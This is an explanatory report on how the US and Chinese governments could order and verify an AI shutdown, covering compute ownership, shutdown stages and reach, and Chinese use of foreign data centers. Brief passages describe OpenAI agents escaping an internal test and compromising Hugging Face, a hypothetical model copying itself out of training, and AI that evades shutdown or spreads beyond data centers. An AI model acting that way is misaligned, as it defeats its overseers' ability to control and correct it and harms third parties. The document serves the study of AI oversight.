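# State-ordered AI shutdown in China and the United States: who controls the computing power and how fast it could be stopped

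## What a government would have to do to freeze AI

A state-ordered AI shutdown is a government order to stop training AI systems, using them, or both. A small example came on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). Access returned in stages, the last on July 1. A common view is that China could order a much larger shutdown and carry it out faster, because its state coordinates a national computing network while private companies own American data centers.

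AI systems run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centers. The chips and the buildings that house them are together called compute. A company produces a model in a training run, in which the chips spend weeks or months adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. These numbers, called the model weights, can be stored in a file. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. During training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy from which training can resume after a fault. Running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks is called inference.

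Training an AI model takes far more hardware than running it, which accounts for much of the difficulty of a freeze. GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 GPUs to train, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Barnett estimates that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A government can therefore look for training runs in a small number of very large buildings, but to find every copy of a finished model it may have to search anywhere with a rack of servers.

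Many of the large data centers belong to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba that rent out computing. Some AI developers keep their models' weights private and sell access, while others, notably Chinese companies, release open-weight models that anyone can download. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, compares a closed model to a restaurant dish and an open one to a published recipe. A government can order a company to stop offering a closed model, but it has no way to recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

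### Four different orders

The phrase "kill switch" covers at least four orders, which differ in who must obey them and in what keeps running afterwards.

In the smallest kind of freeze, the government orders a developer to stop serving one model. Customers lose access, but the weights stay on the developer's disks. The June order had this effect.

To stop one training run, a government would send an order to the developer and the data center's operator. The order would not affect finished models. The company would lose little work because it would still have the checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. But anyone else with a copy could resume the run on other machines, so a lasting order would have to cover the checkpoint as well as the chips.

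Stopping all frontier training is a much larger task, because the government must first define what counts as frontier training. Barnett describes a regime that bans training runs above a set amount of computation, gathers every large cluster of chips into monitored data centers, and lets people keep using existing models. Officials would need to know where the clusters are and have some way to tell training from inference in data centers used for both.

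An order to stop all AI computing removes that last problem, since operators can switch everything off. It also takes AI away from every business and public service that relies on it, which is why Barnett treats powering down the chips as a last resort.

### Time to freeze and reach

The time to freeze runs from the first sign of danger to a confirmed halt. It is the sum of five stages:

time to freeze = detect + decide + transmit + execute + verify

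Detecting a problem includes finding its cause, which can take longer than noticing it. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an internal test at OpenAI, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained to OpenAI that it had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time."

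Someone must then decide whether to act. OpenAI's responders pause the suspect activity by default unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, The Next Web (2026) reports. A government that has to assemble officials, lawyers and evidence will usually need longer. Transmission ends when the order reaches a person able to carry it out, and execution ends when the machines stop.

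A government could verify the shutdown of a data center more easily than the deletion of model weights. For a whole data center, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes cutting both the primary and the backup power supply, then checking the building's power draw and perhaps its heat. No such check exists for files, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem.

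The total time is the sum of the stages, so speeding up a short stage saves little. If detection takes four days, cutting execution from four hours to four minutes shortens the total by less than 4%. A country with excellent control over its machines could therefore still be slow to freeze AI.

Speed is also only half of the matter. The other half is reach:

reach = compute or model copies stopped ÷ all the compute or model copies that matter

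A government might have to choose between two hypothetical orders against a harmful service. The fast order takes effect in two hours but stops only half of the copies, while the slow one takes two days but stops 95%. Over ten days, the fast order leaves the equivalent of 121 hours of full activity (2 hours, plus half of the remaining 238), and the slow one leaves about 58. Over the first day alone, however, the fast order leaves 13 hours and the slow one leaves 24, so a government facing an attack that will end within a day should prefer the fast order.

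A high percentage can still mislead, because the chips a freeze misses may be enough to matter. If a country had ten million AI chips, again an invented figure, a training freeze with 99% reach would leave 100,000 running. That is the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model, although someone would have to bring those chips together or link them over long distances. The problem is worse with open weights, because nobody knows how many copies exist and so nobody can calculate what share a freeze has reached. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a scenario in which the Chinese developer Z.ai discovers that a model it has already published is dangerous. Its staff are talking to the authorities, but neither can get the copies back.

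### Where to apply the stop

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji et al., 2026) in November 2026. The paper sorts the options into "intervention levels", from physical hardware up to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners" with the technical control to carry out a shutdown. An intervention owner may be neither the system's developer nor the technology's owner. The table below adapts the scheme to five levels and adds the party that would usually hold the controls.

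| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole cluster | Data center operator |
| Facility | Cut power to one hall | Cut grid and backup power to the site | Data center operator; the power company for the grid supply only |
| Cloud account | Suspend one customer | Suspend every customer running a given model | Hyperscaler |
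| Model service | Block one user | Withdraw the model | Developer, or a company hosting the model |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses | Internet and network providers |

An agent can be stopped at more points than a simple chatbot. A model only produces text, as Perez points out, and a separate program turns that text into actions such as sending an email. Revoking the program's passwords or closing its account stops the actions, whatever the model writes.

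Narrow measures do less damage but require more information. Feldgoise and colleagues write that before ordering one, officials may need to know where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to check the result. In the four days before OpenAI identified its own agents, no government could have sent a narrow order to the right company. In June, a narrowly written order led to a worldwide withdrawal because the nationality of Anthropic's users was unknown.

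To impose broad measures on a data center, a government needs to know little more than its location. The technology is also more developed than for selective controls. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdle to imposing controls on a whole data center, but judge that selective controls built into chips or software lack even working prototypes. However, broad measures can also disrupt computing unrelated to AI in the same data center, so Scher and Thiergart advise against housing the two together.

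### Two cases through the five stages

In the first of two hypothetical cases, engineers see a model trying to copy itself out of its test environment while it is still in training at one known data center. In the second, attackers are using a finished model against a power grid, and six hosting companies run that model in forty data centers. The durations below are illustrative, not measured.

| Stage | Training run at one known site | Model served from forty sites |
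|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Decide | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Transmit | 30 minutes | 6 hours |
| Execute | 30 minutes | 12 hours |
| Verify | 3 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to freeze | 12 hours | 126 hours |

If a model misbehaves during training, the developer already knows which model it is and where it runs. The operator can end the job after one call, and an inspector can read the power meter and secure the checkpoints. The shutdown covers every copy of the model if nobody has copied the weights elsewhere.

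To stop the served model, investigators must first establish which model the attackers are using and who hosts it. Officials then have to find someone with authority at each of six companies. The sites can shut down in parallel, so the execution stage lasts as long as the slowest site takes. Verification takes longest because every site needs its own check. If four of forty equal sites never comply, reach is 90%, and any copy outside the forty lowers it further without anyone noticing.

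The June order falls between the two. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night with a report on how to bypass the model's safeguards. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull its newest model, and at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to take both down. A formal letter followed at about 5:30 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. Most of the day went into deciding, and the last two working stages, transmission and execution, took about four and a half hours. The stop was quick, even though people around the world were using the model, because a single company could withdraw it. The speed of a shutdown seems to depend more on how many parties must act than on how many buildings are involved.

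### Three views

China's government could save a good deal of time in transmitting and executing a shutdown order because it already monitors much of the country's computing power, helps to allocate work among the machines and supervises AI developers. By the end of March 2026 the country had 1.88 million petaflops of AI computing capacity (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), with more than 80% of it in eight national hubs, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. A national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected about 72% of the total. The state also regulates algorithms directly while it organises and subsidises the data centers, whereas Washington takes a lighter touch, according to American Affairs. However, connecting a data center to a platform may not give the state control over it. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, describes a national trial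 platform, possibly a different one, that monitors 1,129 facilities but can schedule only 110,000 petaflops, which is about 6% of the national total if the two figures use the same measure.

Those who think the United States could move as fast as China argue that private ownership is no obstacle when there are few owners. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony. Spending does not measure their share of computing power, but it suggests that an order might need to reach only a few companies. *China's AI Policies* (2026) also finds that the American industry is concentrated and the Chinese one more dispersed, so Beijing's coordination would partly solve a problem that Washington does not have. The June order also shows that the US government can act without a law written for the purpose. Small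 Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power but no coherent framework for using it. This is a serious objection on legal grounds, though the lack of rules may even make a shutdown faster.

On the third view, neither government can rely on a freeze because nobody has tried one at scale. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, China and elsewhere and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. Congress has not passed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would fine companies up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Emergency preparedness for AI in China is underdeveloped, according to *Frontier Safety Policies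 for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). The system itself might also resist. Companies are building emergency shutdown mechanisms, but researchers do not yet know whether people can stop an AI designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown fairly straightforward while an AI remains inside data centers, but possibly infeasible once it has spread to personal computers.

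Four kinds of evidence bear on these views. Ownership records show how many parties an order must reach and the most computing power it could stop. Legal texts show who may decide and by what procedure, though the June order shows that a government may act without stating its legal basis. Data center engineering determines the minimum time needed to carry out and verify a shutdown. Past government orders are the only source of measured times for the whole process, and most of them did not concern AI.

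## Who owns and operates the computing power in each country

An order to stop AI has to reach someone who can switch the machines off, and that person often works for a different company from the one that built the model. A large data center can involve three parties: the owner of the chips, the operator of the building and the tenant whose jobs run there. In the United States, a few companies fill most of these roles. China has more kinds of owner, and the state's share is easy to overestimate because official totals group computing power by location and don't break it down by owner.

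The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70% of this computing power and Chinese companies just over 5%.

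The 5% excludes chips smuggled into China despite American export controls and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 460,000 of these come from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling, 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers and just over a million from machines in other countries. The chips inside China, which a Chinese order could reach most directly, therefore add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world total.

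An older estimate that still circulates, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gives the United States 75% and China 15%. It uses public data that Epoch AI collected on more than 500 large systems. That study sorted supercomputers by country, while the newer work sorts chips by the company that bought them, so the two Chinese figures do not show that China lost two-thirds of its share in a year.

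### China's hubs and the owners inside them

China launched its East Data, West Computing program in 2022 because most of the demand for computing is in the eastern cities, where building is expensive, while the western provinces have cheap renewable energy and few customers. The government named eight hub regions containing ten data center clusters. Four hubs are populous economic regions: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia.

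Some of the inland sites have grown fast. Qingyang, a city in Gansu, had no large server halls when the government approved it as a hub location in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had more than 110,000 petaflops of computing capacity, and planners expected over 200,000 by the end of 2026, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026).

More than 80% of national AI computing capacity is in these hubs, which shows officials roughly where the data centers are but does not mean the state controls them. Each hub is a whole region, and those around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong include much of the country's technology industry. A large share of Chinese data centers would therefore be inside a hub regardless of who owned them.

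The official national total looks plausible. CGTN gives the 1.88 million petaflops at 16-bit precision, at which an H100 performs about one petaflop, so the total is equivalent to around 1.9 million H100s. That is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but the match may be partly luck, since the two counts have different dates and may not cover the same machines.

Four groups own or run the data centers:

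- **State telecom carriers.** China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom all run data centers. China Mobile has a large one in Qingyang, and its branch in Hubei province alone has 27 municipal data centers and 42 computing nodes, some of them still under construction. The state is pushing for more. In February 2026 the head of the commission that supervises central state-owned enterprises urged them to act as key providers of AI computing infrastructure, as reported in China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026).
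- **Local governments.** More than 30 cities are developing AI computing centers, according to Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*. Technology firms and state-owned enterprises lead these projects, so a center that carries a city's name may have a company at the controls.
- **Technology companies.** Alibaba has a large site at Zhangbei in Hebei, and Huawei has sites at Horinger in Inner Mongolia and Wuhu in Anhui. ByteDance and Tencent also run large fleets of machines.
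- **Independent operators.** Companies such as VNET build data centers and lease space in them. VNET's site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in the country.

How much each group owns is unknown. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts all Chinese buyers into a single category and warns against treating it as government ownership. The evidence from individual sites points toward companies as the owners. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, which is in one of the eight national hubs, and the other very large Chinese sites that Epoch AI has identified are named after Huawei, Alibaba or VNET, not a carrier or a city. The carriers and cities may own many smaller sites, however, so the largest ones are a poor guide to the total.

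### What the national computing platform does

The belief that Beijing could stop AI from a control room rests largely on the national computing platform, a name that seems to cover two systems. One is a test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, which monitors computing capacity across the country and is meant to help schedule its use. The other, described in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025), is a marketplace that links provincial platforms. The central government, local governments, state-owned enterprises and private investors founded the marketplace together.

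A job would pass through such a system in four steps.

First, providers and customers register with the marketplace, which had over 1,000 business users and more than 100 providers of computing power by the end of July 2025. Registration requires a common way to describe machines. In 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other Chinese bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which instructs agencies to unify how they identify computing resources and authenticate identities.

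The monitoring system at Pengcheng Laboratory collects data on where computing capacity is, how heavily customers are using it and how much is free. It covers all ten clusters and some places outside the hubs, which together have 1.37 million petaflops of capacity.

The software then matches each job to a data center based on the job's urgency, the customer's budget and the type of chip needed. Remote surgery would go to a nearby center with a fast connection. Training a large model can be delayed and run in a distant province.

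Finally, the network carries the job and its data to the chosen data center, where the machines run it. Computing power itself does not move, as People's Daily explains, so the comparison with a power grid is misleading. A grid controller can cut off a customer by opening a switch, but a scheduling platform can stop a running job only if the data center's operator has given the platform that control.

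Coverage is still growing. The first ten regions to connect to the marketplace, in August 2025, were Jiangsu, Shandong, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Henan, Shanxi, Liaoning, Qinghai, Ningxia and Xinjiang. The organizers planned to reach 20 by the end of 2025, including Guangdong, and all 31 by 2028. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) reported that the monitoring platform covered about 70% of AI computing resources in August 2026. It also described many "computing silos", centers that different regions have built to different standards.

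The technology for moving jobs between computing centers is also new. In February 2025, the *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) offered support to companies and institutes that could develop it. The target for 2026 was a system able to manage at least five centers in different places, with pilots in at least two industries. This target suggests that the government was not yet dispatching work across the whole country, which is consistent with the CCPIT figures showing that a trial platform could schedule only a small part of national capacity.

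The scheduling provisions of the 2023 plan and the 2025 notice cover placing jobs, sharing resources and raising utilisation, but give the platform no power to halt a private tenant's job. Zhang Huawei, who manages the product side of China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that the goal was to match supply and demand, and listed "whether a unified scheduling authority is needed" among the questions still to settle. Zhang wants the system to rely on market-based matching and pricing. On this evidence, the platform is a broker with very good information about the market. Beijing may well be able to order a company to stop by other legal means, but it would give that order to the company, not the platform.

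The platform could still speed up a freeze. Officials could use it to find heavily loaded data centers, refuse new jobs that came through it, and check whether utilisation fell after an order. This would help with detection and verification, which took much of the time in the hypothetical cases above.

The gaps are large, however. A company that trains a model on its own cluster does not need to send the job through a marketplace. About 510,000 petaflops of national capacity, equivalent to roughly 500,000 H100s, was also outside the monitoring system in March 2026. That is five times the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model, although these machines are presumably spread across many sites.

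### Whose machines Chinese developers train on

Several leading Chinese developers have or are building their own computing clusters. Alibaba owns and uses the Zhangbei site. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. Z.ai intends to train its GLM models there, and has built or operates several other clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data center in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

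Most of this evidence is thin because the Z.ai report relies on one unnamed source and the DeepSeek chips are only planned. Still, none of these accounts describes a leading model being trained on a state carrier's machines. If they are typical, Beijing's most useful contacts in an emergency would be engineers at technology companies, as Washington's would be. Some of the Chinese companies also rent machines abroad, where a Chinese order may be harder to enforce.

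### American owners

The table below uses Epoch AI's estimates to divide the world's AI computing power by owner at the end of 2025. The combined total for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle and the total for all other owners were calculated by subtraction.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | about 25% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | about 11% |
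| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 7 million | about 35% |
| SpaceX (through xAI, which it later acquired) | about 0.55 million | about 3% |
| All Chinese companies | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 4 million | about 20% |

Google alone owned several times as much computing power as all Chinese companies together, most of it from chips it designed itself. Epoch AI estimates that ownership has also become more concentrated, with the five hyperscalers' combined share rising from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. SpaceX has moved up since then, because its Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee has grown to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

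Capital spending, a secondary and less precise measure, gives a similar picture. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than the $532 billion that China plans to invest in AI computing over five years, by Hart's account. Spending also covers land, buildings and equipment that will not be ready for years, and the Chinese figure may leave out companies' own spending.

The US government's own share must be small, because it can only be part of the "everyone else" row, along with every other government, every university and dozens of specialised cloud companies. The largest of these companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity and probably owned more computing power than xAI at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Every named owner in Epoch AI's list of large AI data centers is a company. The government therefore has almost no computing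 power of its own to switch off, and would depend on private companies to carry out a shutdown.

### Which American developer runs on whose machines

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The table combines the usage estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the list of suppliers in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

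| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (90% range) | Who owns the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave; contracts with Amazon and Google |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Amazon, Google; since 2026 also SpaceX and CoreWeave |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta; also Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
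| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | SpaceX |

When a developer rents computing power, a government can order either the developer or the hardware's owner to stop the work. If Anthropic refused an order or could not carry it out, Amazon could suspend Anthropic's account or shut down the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly half of the five developers' total. Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly own the hardware they use to train their models, so in most cases there is no second company to order.

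AI developers sometimes rent computing power from their competitors. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center with the equivalent of around 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. An order to SpaceX to power down its data centers would now stop work at two leading developers at once. Officials relying on year-old information would not know this.

The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were in working data centers at the end of 2025, assuming new chips take about three months to install, so the five accounted for about 38%. The rest ran other work, such as social media systems that choose posts and advertisements, models from smaller developers, and tools for biology or robotics. An order to stop all AI computing would halt that work too.

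Even within one developer, a training freeze would leave many machines running. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training. In 2024 most of its research computing power went to experiments, and a minority went to the final training runs that produce finished models. A government that wanted to stop progress toward more capable models would have to decide whether its order covered the experiments.

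### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's Horinger campus is one of the largest AI data centers in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States, the largest AI data center in the world by computing power.

They started with satellite images. AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones, so the type and number of cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the machines inside can use. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because it had very little cooling equipment. That left four buildings with room for 286 megawatts of computing hardware. Blurred colours on the cooling fans showed that the blades were turning, and vapour was rising from a cooling tower at one building. From these and other signs, they judged that three of the four buildings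 were in use.

Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from power capacity by assuming that Huawei fills each new building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the weaker 910B. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have about 13% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

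Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) supply the power figures below.

| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Huawei | SpaceX |
| Working computing power (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | about 1.1 million |
| Power for computing hardware | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,160 |
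| Planned power | 351 MW by early 2028 | 1,531 MW in 2027 |

Colossus 2 has about fourteen times the computing power but uses less than six times the electricity, because its chips do more work per watt. An inspector who compared only the two sites' electricity use would underestimate the difference in their computing power.

The American site is the easier target for a freeze. Shutting it down in Tennessee would remove as much computing power as shutting down fourteen sites the size of Horinger. China probably has few other sites as large as Horinger. Of the candidates that Cottier and Bye examined in depth, only VNET's site in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu are likely to match or slightly exceed it. To halt training, Chinese officials would also have to look at many smaller clusters, including any with around 10,000 chips, the bottom of Barnett's range. The United States has small clusters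 too, but it does a larger share of its frontier work at a few very large sites.

### How many organisations would have to obey

The number of organisations involved depends on whom the government instructs. It could instruct only the developers, who know which jobs are training runs and can end them cleanly. Or it could instruct the owners of the machines as well, in case a developer resists or has lost control of its systems.

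The five US developers in the usage table are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX. Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the machines they use, so a government that wanted to instruct the main owners as well as the developers would need to add only Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. These nine organisations own roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, some of it outside the United States.

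The Chinese count requires more judgement because there is no comparable table of who uses what. A reasonable list of leading developers includes eight companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Meituan. Huawei, the three state carriers and VNET are the most obvious other owners of machines or the buildings that house them, and they bring the total to thirteen.

| Who receives the order | United States | China |
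|---|---|---|
| Developers only | 5 | about 8 |
| Developers and main owners or operators | 9 | about 13 |
| Smaller hosts as well | several dozen | more than 40 |

The last row assumes that each of the 30 or so Chinese cities with an AI computing center has a separate operator. For the United States, it covers the dozens of specialised cloud companies, such as Lambda and Nebius. In both countries, the number of calls grows quickly when the government tries to reach the last few percent of the machines.

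The American list has five to nine companies, few enough for officials to reach in one conference call. China's is somewhat longer, at thirteen organisations, and at least nine of them are neither big state-owned carriers nor central state-owned enterprises. These counts give little support to the common view that China could stop its computing faster. If it can, the reason must be that its operators would obey sooner or that officials could give the order with less preparation.

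A short list also carries a risk, because if one of nine companies refuses or makes a mistake, a large share of the computing power keeps running. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's total.

### What the inventories miss

Every figure above is an estimate or an official total that outsiders cannot check, and some of the errors would matter in an emergency.

Companies often announce computing capacity years before it is working. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should have about 2,263 megawatts of power for computing, more than any other data center that Epoch AI tracks, but not until 2028. Chips also sit in warehouses and unfinished data centers before they are used. If installation takes six months, perhaps only 12 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. A shutdown order based on sales records would therefore cover millions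 of chips that were not yet in use.

China's official totals also use different units. MIIT counted 788 exaflops of AI computing power in June 2025, according to Zhu. Nine months later, the official total was 1.88 million petaflops (1,880 exaflops). Either China more than doubled its capacity or the two totals measure different things. They may use different numerical precision, since a chip performs more operations per second when each uses fewer digits. China's 2025 target of 300 exaflops for general computing referred to 32-bit arithmetic (Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*), while the 2026 total refers to 16-bit.

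H100-equivalents can understate a chip's capacity for inference, which means running finished models. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they do arithmetic slowly. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. A government that used H100-equivalents to plan a freeze on inference could badly underestimate how much these chips can do.

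Idle machines also distort the count. At Horinger, Epoch AI assumes that the next building will fill about 76% of its racks, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. The 2023 action plan told officials to scrutinise new projects in areas where less than half of the rack space was in use, so unused space was common enough to worry Beijing. Counting idle chips overstates how much a freeze would stop, since they aren't running anything. But officials could not ignore them, because anyone with the checkpoint from a halted training run could use them to restart it.

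Some owners hide their machines. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that smuggled chips might make up about a third of China's computing power, with estimates from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single criminal case. These chips are hidden from American investigators, but Beijing may know much more about where they are. Washington also lacks information about who uses American companies' computing power. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of theirs serves companies based in China, and none would say.

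## Computing power and model copies outside each government's reach

Chinese developers rent a good deal of computing power in other countries, where Chinese officials cannot enter the data centers or cut off their electricity. American companies also have machines abroad, though probably a smaller share of their total. Both governments have even less control over downloaded copies of open-weight models.

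### Chinese developers in foreign data centers

*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign machines make up 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the rental demand is in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's count of just over a million H100-equivalents abroad implies a share of more than a third.

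Both figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million and calls this "the mother of all uncertainties". It assigned a range of sizes to each foreign cluster it could identify, then added a multiplier for clusters nobody has found. The biggest variable was a ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia.

Some individual deals are better documented. Tan (2026) describes several in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions another in Johor. The B200 in the table is an Nvidia chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, and has about 2.5 times the H100's computing power.

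| Place | Chinese user | Reported scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | ByteDance | Cluster with Oracle, size uncertain | ChinaTalk |
| Johor, Malaysia | Alibaba | Nvidia chips that a company called Speedmatrix operated, number unknown | The Business Times |
| Indonesia | INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Tan |
| Japan | Tencent | 15,000 B200 chips for $1.2 billion | Tan |
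| Finland | ByteDance | Data centers, size unknown | Garcia Herrero |

Tencent's deal covers computing power equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, which is within Barnett's range for training a frontier model. Tan judges that INF Tech has enough chips to adapt an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one.

Sources disagree about whether Chinese companies can train large models this way. ChinaTalk doubts it because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. But Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) summarises reporting by The Information that foreign Nvidia chips were also decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Latency would be a serious problem for a training run split across scattered sites, but it matters much less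 when all the chips are in one building and only the engineers are far away. A commenter on ChinaTalk's article suggested that China's restrictions on sending its users' data abroad are a likelier obstacle.

Chinese companies rent computing power abroad because American export controls keep the best Nvidia chips out of China. Renting machines inside the United States was also legal when Tan wrote in May 2026, but Tan thinks the companies probably prefer other countries because Washington has more power to gather intelligence within its own borders. The preference is hard to confirm because much less information exists about Chinese customers of data centers in the United States.

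### What Beijing can still do abroad

Beijing can give its order to the company. Its engineers start and stop training jobs over a network, so they can end a job in Johor about as quickly as one in Inner Mongolia. This is inferred from how remote computing works, not from an actual order by Beijing. Chinese technology companies already follow state instructions about hardware. Tan notes that Beijing has required them to use more Chinese-made chips, even though American ones are faster.

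Beijing would find it harder to verify a shutdown abroad than at home. Chinese inspectors could not read the power meter in a Malaysian building without the host's permission, so Beijing would have to trust the developer's records or ask the data center's operator. The checkpoint might also remain on a foreign disk. If the developer refused to obey or had lost control of its system, a foreign operator would have no obvious duty to act on a Chinese order.

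Beijing also has influence through bank lending, though it works more slowly. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion of a loan to ByteDance, 64% of the total, reportedly to pay for data centers in Southeast Asia. The state could press the banks to withhold money from future projects, but that would not stop a training run already under way.

### The American rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued the rule. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, and the stated aim was to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on chip shipments.

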